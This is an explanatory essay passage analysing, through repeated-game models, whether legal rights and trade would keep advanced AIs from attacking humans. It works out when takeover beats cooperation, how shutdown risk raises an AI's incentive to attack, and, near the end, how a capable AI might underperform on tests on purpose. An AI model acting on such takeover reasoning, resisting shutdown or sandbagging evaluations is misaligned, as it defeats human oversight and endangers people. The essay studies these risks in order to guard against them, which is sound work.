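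The contract, property and tort rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make such deals possible. With contract rights, either side could sue if the other broke a deal. Property rights would let an AI keep what it earned. Salib points out in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, his podcast interview with Filan, that under current law a company could take all the money in its AI's digital wallet, because the money belongs to the company.

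Tort rights would let an AI sue people who harmed it, for example by smashing its servers. Without these rights, people could force an AI to work by threatening it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Portugal, where inquisitors extorted money from rich Jewish merchants by threatening to prosecute them. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese because they couldn't recover their loans from anyone the Inquisition had imprisoned.

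Salib accepts that the AI would also need protection from being switched off at will and from a company that wanted to direct all of its work. Filan asked why anyone would pay to build such an AI. Salib suggested that it could owe its makers perhaps 15% or 20% of its revenue until their investors had made a large profit. This would make trade slightly less valuable to the AI. If its makers took 15% of the 3 it gained from each exchange, it would need 1,961 exchanges instead of 1,667 to gain more than it would by attacking.

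Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that people have. They oppose rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private, because an AI could use these to become much more powerful quickly or in secret.

### Discounting and shrinking gains

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 in ten years, and an AI might have a similar preference. The discount factor, *d*, is the weight given to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and the same gain a round later is worth 2.43. An endless series of such gains is worth

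3/(1 − *d*).

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and that including it would generally just mean cooperation needed more rounds to win. That claim is true only if the AI is very patient.

| Discount factor | Value of trading forever | Exchanges needed to do better than an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1,667 |
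| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | no number is enough |
| 0.99 | 300 | no number is enough |

Peace takes less patience when the two sides trade more often, as long as each exchange is still worth 3. If a round lasts a day, the AI has to value a payoff a year from now at more than about 80% of the same payoff today. If a round lasts a week, the threshold is 97%.

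But each exchange might become less valuable as AI improves. If the gain shrinks by a share *g* every round, the total is

3/(1 − *d*(1 − *g*)).

Suppose the gain falls by 1% a round. Even an AI that doesn't discount the future can then expect only 300 from trading forever, compared with 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more only if *d*(1 − *g*) is above 0.9994, so the gain can't shrink by more than 0.06% a round. With daily rounds, that is about 20% a year. If the gain fell 13-fold a year, as the cost of AI work did in Roodman and Bye's study, trading forever would be worth only about 430.

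The risk of being shut down has the same effect. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) supposes that humans have a fixed chance of switching off an AI in each round. The value of cooperating follows the same formula, with the chance of shutdown in place of *g*. In Salib and Goldstein's game, a daily shutdown risk of 0.06% (about one in five over a year) would be enough to make attacking the better choice. Legal rights are supposed to reduce that risk, but an AI might doubt that the next government would respect them.

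But patience doesn't always make an AI more peaceful. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attacker gets a single payoff, so a patient AI prefers years of trade. In Saklakov's model, an AI that takes over keeps earning its usual reward in every later round, without the risk of shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown each round, cooperating is worth about 50 rounds of reward. Taking over is worth 99, minus any losses from the takeover itself, so the AI should attack unless those losses exceed about 49 rounds of reward.

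Land and power stations likewise keep producing after someone seizes them. Suppose an attack costs an AI 1,000 but raises its income from 3 to 4 a round. The AI should attack if its discount factor is above 0.999 and keep trading if it is less patient. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates the value of attacking if people have a real chance of winning. But his model is a good reason not to assume that an AI with long-term aims will be peaceful.

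### When both sides can see the end coming

Backward induction means deciding what to do now by reasoning back from the last round. Suppose everyone knows that robots will replace human workers after round 10,000. In that round, the AI can gain 3 by trading or 5,000 by attacking, so it will attack. Humans expect this and attack in round 9,999. The AI expects that, so it attacks in round 9,998. By the same reasoning, they end up fighting in the first round, although 10,000 rounds of trade would have earned each side 30,000.

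This assumes that attackers keep what they have earned. But Salib and Goldstein say that even with their own payoffs, cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed number of rounds.

Filan raised this problem with Salib, recalling that the mathematician John von Neumann had wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union immediately, arguing that if it was going to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, it might as well do it today. Filan said that AIs are easier to improve than people, so both sides might foresee a time when AIs could take whatever they wanted. Humans would then want to attack before that time came, and AIs would want to attack before humans did.

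Salib agreed that if everyone can predict a war, they have a reason to start it now. He thought people should be "medium worried" about this. But an end to trade two million years away would be too distant to affect anyone's decisions. He added that countries usually behave as if trade could continue indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but it buys coffee from Guatemalans instead.

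Salib said cooperation can work only if it isn't obvious to either side that humans will soon lose their comparative advantage. Filan joked that researchers then shouldn't look into it, or at least shouldn't tell the AIs what they find. Salib thought that knowing more would probably still be better, because people could use the law to make trade last longer. For example, AIs might keep their rights only if they accepted rules that slowed AI progress.

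Uncertainty about when trade will end is not enough to make trade worth more than an attack, though. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last, the AI can expect only 300 from trade. For trade to be worth more than an attack, that chance has to be below 0.06%.

If trade is likely to last that long, a little uncertainty may help a lot. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, studies games in which each player privately knows a date by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even if the players' dates are so closely related that they have nearly the same information. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, study games in which the future matters less and less, for example because the chance of another round keeps falling. For an important class of these games, they identify when some cooperation can still survive.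 Trade between humans and AIs would be a hard case, because an attack could still gain 5,000 when little trade was left to lose.

Cooperation could also collapse before the value of trade falls to 5,000. If humans attack, an AI gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking too, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks humans are to attack. If future trade is worth 10,000, the AI should trade if it thinks humans are more than 17% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 5,100 it needs to be 91% sure. Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs rights early, before they are dangerous, partly to convince them that humans intend to cooperate.

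### How people and AI models behave in repeated games

Researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. In this game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play it repeatedly, with some chance of another round after each one. They cheated less when another round was more likely, and the size of the effect was close to what theory predicts.

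*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 AI models in ten-round games. Some cheated throughout, some cooperated until near the end, and others mostly cooperated even in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish them. Typically, only 10–20% of people cooperate in a round they know is the last.

Cooperation seems to last longer when players don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the game always lasted 15 rounds, but the models didn't know this. Their average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round.

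*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a game would end after each round. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, Google's Gemini became less willing to cooperate again after the other player had cheated it, while OpenAI's model became more forgiving. At 75%, Gemini always cheated.

So at least one model responded to a shorter future much as theory predicts, and others didn't. But the models were playing for points, and those that cooperated in the last round may not have worked backward from it. These results are weak evidence about what an AI with its own aims would do if it could gain control of most of the world's resources.

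Salib and Goldstein also cite research on human conflicts. One review found that about twice as many studies link trade between countries to peace as to conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can make people less willing to fight. But in none of these cases was one side improving so fast that it might soon have no use for the other.

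### Whether a more capable AI would trade for longer

Salib's main reply to Filan was that AIs might not outgrow trade as they improve. In his prime-number example, the AI never runs out of work, because there are infinitely many primes. As it gets better at finding them, it gives up more primes for every hour of compute it spends sweeping around its servers, so it has more reason to hire a human to sweep. Salib concluded that the more capable this AI is, the longer it will trade.

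Suppose hiring a cleaner saves the AI one hour of compute, in which it could find 1,000 primes, while taking what she owns would get it 50 hours, enough to find 50,000. If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, hiring her gains it 10,000 primes and robbing her gains it 500,000. Robbing her is still worth 50 times as much as hiring her, so this improvement doesn't make the AI any more inclined to trade. If it also gets robots that can do her job with six minutes of compute, hiring her saves it only those six minutes, and robbing her is worth 500 times as much.

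In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) proves a more general version of this. In his model, greater capability increases what an AI gains from working with people and what it could do alone by the same proportion. The outcome depends on the share of its output that the AI could produce without human help. If it could produce 70% alone, it would give people at most 30% of all resources in return for their help. That would be enough if people needed 10% to live as well as they did before AI. If it could produce 95% alone, it would give them at most 5%, which wouldn't be enough unless people could also threaten to do it serious damage.

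Salib also supposed that the AI might value each new prime more than the last. This would make it more dangerous, because it would be more willing to gamble on an attack on humanity that might fail. If the value it gets is the square of the number of primes it finds, for example, a coin flip between 200 primes and none is worth twice as much to it as 100 primes for certain.

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy won't want to hire people, because people use energy too and do less with it. They write that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply "and let humans starve in the dark." Like Smith's, their argument works better if the AI is short of chips. They think a more powerful AI might be safer in this respect, since it could build fusion reactors and then be limited by chips instead. But an AI that can build fusion reactors can probably also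 build chip factories, and robots to run them.

They also accept that an AI with unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate. But they think an AI would still have a reason unless it had weapons that cost almost nothing and killed people too quickly for them to destroy anything valuable, or had practically unlimited time, compute and energy. This threshold is too high, because the AI only has to gain more from attacking than from trading, which could happen while war was still expensive and human work was still useful.

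A long period of peace might not mean that an AI will stay peaceful. Suppose trading forever is always worth 30,000 to it, and the value of attacking starts at 5,000 but grows by 0.1% a round. After 1,793 rounds, an attack is worth more than trade, even if the AI has never broken a contract. Salib and Goldstein recognize that giving AIs rights could make things worse by giving them time to become powerful enough to win easily. They still think giving AIs rights is more likely to help than to hurt.

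### Peace on worse terms

Humans and AIs might also stay at peace while people become poorer. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is therefore worth 40% to each side, and both should prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, war is worth 72% to the AI and 8% to humans. They can still avoid war, but humans might have to accept as little as 9% of the world's resources.

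Humans who foresee this might prefer to end cooperation early. Suppose each side has 50 units. If AI development continues, the total will double to 200, but the AI's chance of winning a war will rise to 90%. War would leave 160 units, so the AI could expect 144 and humans 16. If both sides kept the peace and split equally the 40 units that war would have destroyed, humans would get 36, which is 20 more than they could expect from war. But they would do better to stop AI development now and keep their 50.

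A split of 55 for humans and 145 for the AI would leave both better off than stopping. But humans have no reason to believe an AI that promises them 55, because it could demand new terms once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. Mohseni's model suggests that mutual gain isn't enough, and that the AI must also either care about people or be able to bind itself to future terms. He recommends developing ways to bind AIs while humans can still stop them, since an AI could bargain for weaker commitments later.

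### Signs to watch for

Cooperation will last longer if AIs continue to need people and would still lose a lot by attacking them. The table lists what would lengthen or shorten cooperation, with a sign to watch for in each case.

| What could change | Effect on cooperation | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute | Longer, because AIs save scarce compute by hiring people | AI chips stay expensive to rent even as factories make more |
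| A shortage of capable robots | Longer, because AIs need people for repairs and construction | Data centers keep hiring technicians without cutting their pay |
| Demand from AIs for human work | Longer, because AIs lose something useful if trade ends | Businesses run by AI keep hiring people after switching to better models |
| Costly conflict | Longer, because an attack puts what AIs already have at risk | People can still shut down the most capable AIs in realistic drills |
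| Chip factories and power stations that run themselves | Shorter, because AIs no longer need people | Few people work there, and production continues when they strike |
| A shortage of energy or land | Shorter, because people use what AIs want more of | Electricity and farmland get more expensive while chips get cheaper |
| Doubts about AIs' legal rights | Shorter, because AIs expect less future trade | Courts stop enforcing AIs' contracts, or politicians promise to cancel them |
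| A predictable end to trade | Shorter, because each side has a reason to strike first | Companies announce when robots will replace their last human workers |

Even when AIs need human work, the workers may have little bargaining power, like the Sylvanians who competed to sell hotdogs to a single AI. Mohseni reaches the same result for any group whose help an AI can also buy elsewhere. A company that makes an essential part for AI chips could therefore keep its bargaining power long after data center technicians had lost theirs.

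Salib and Goldstein suggest several laws that could prolong cooperation. One would bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and another would bar them from getting better at jobs that people still do best. AIs might also have to report what they use their compute for. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how much it helped an AI escape control. These laws would have to be in place before AIs were strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "Dead Hand" system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. This might hurt AIs much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips.

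Tests of what AIs can do may not give reliable warning that cooperation is about to end. Mohseni points out that if humans would stop any AI that proved too capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on the test, even if it is friendly. Researchers have already shown that language models can underperform on purpose. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AIs use still depends on people. It would be harder for an AI to hide, for example, that a chip factory no longer employed anyone.
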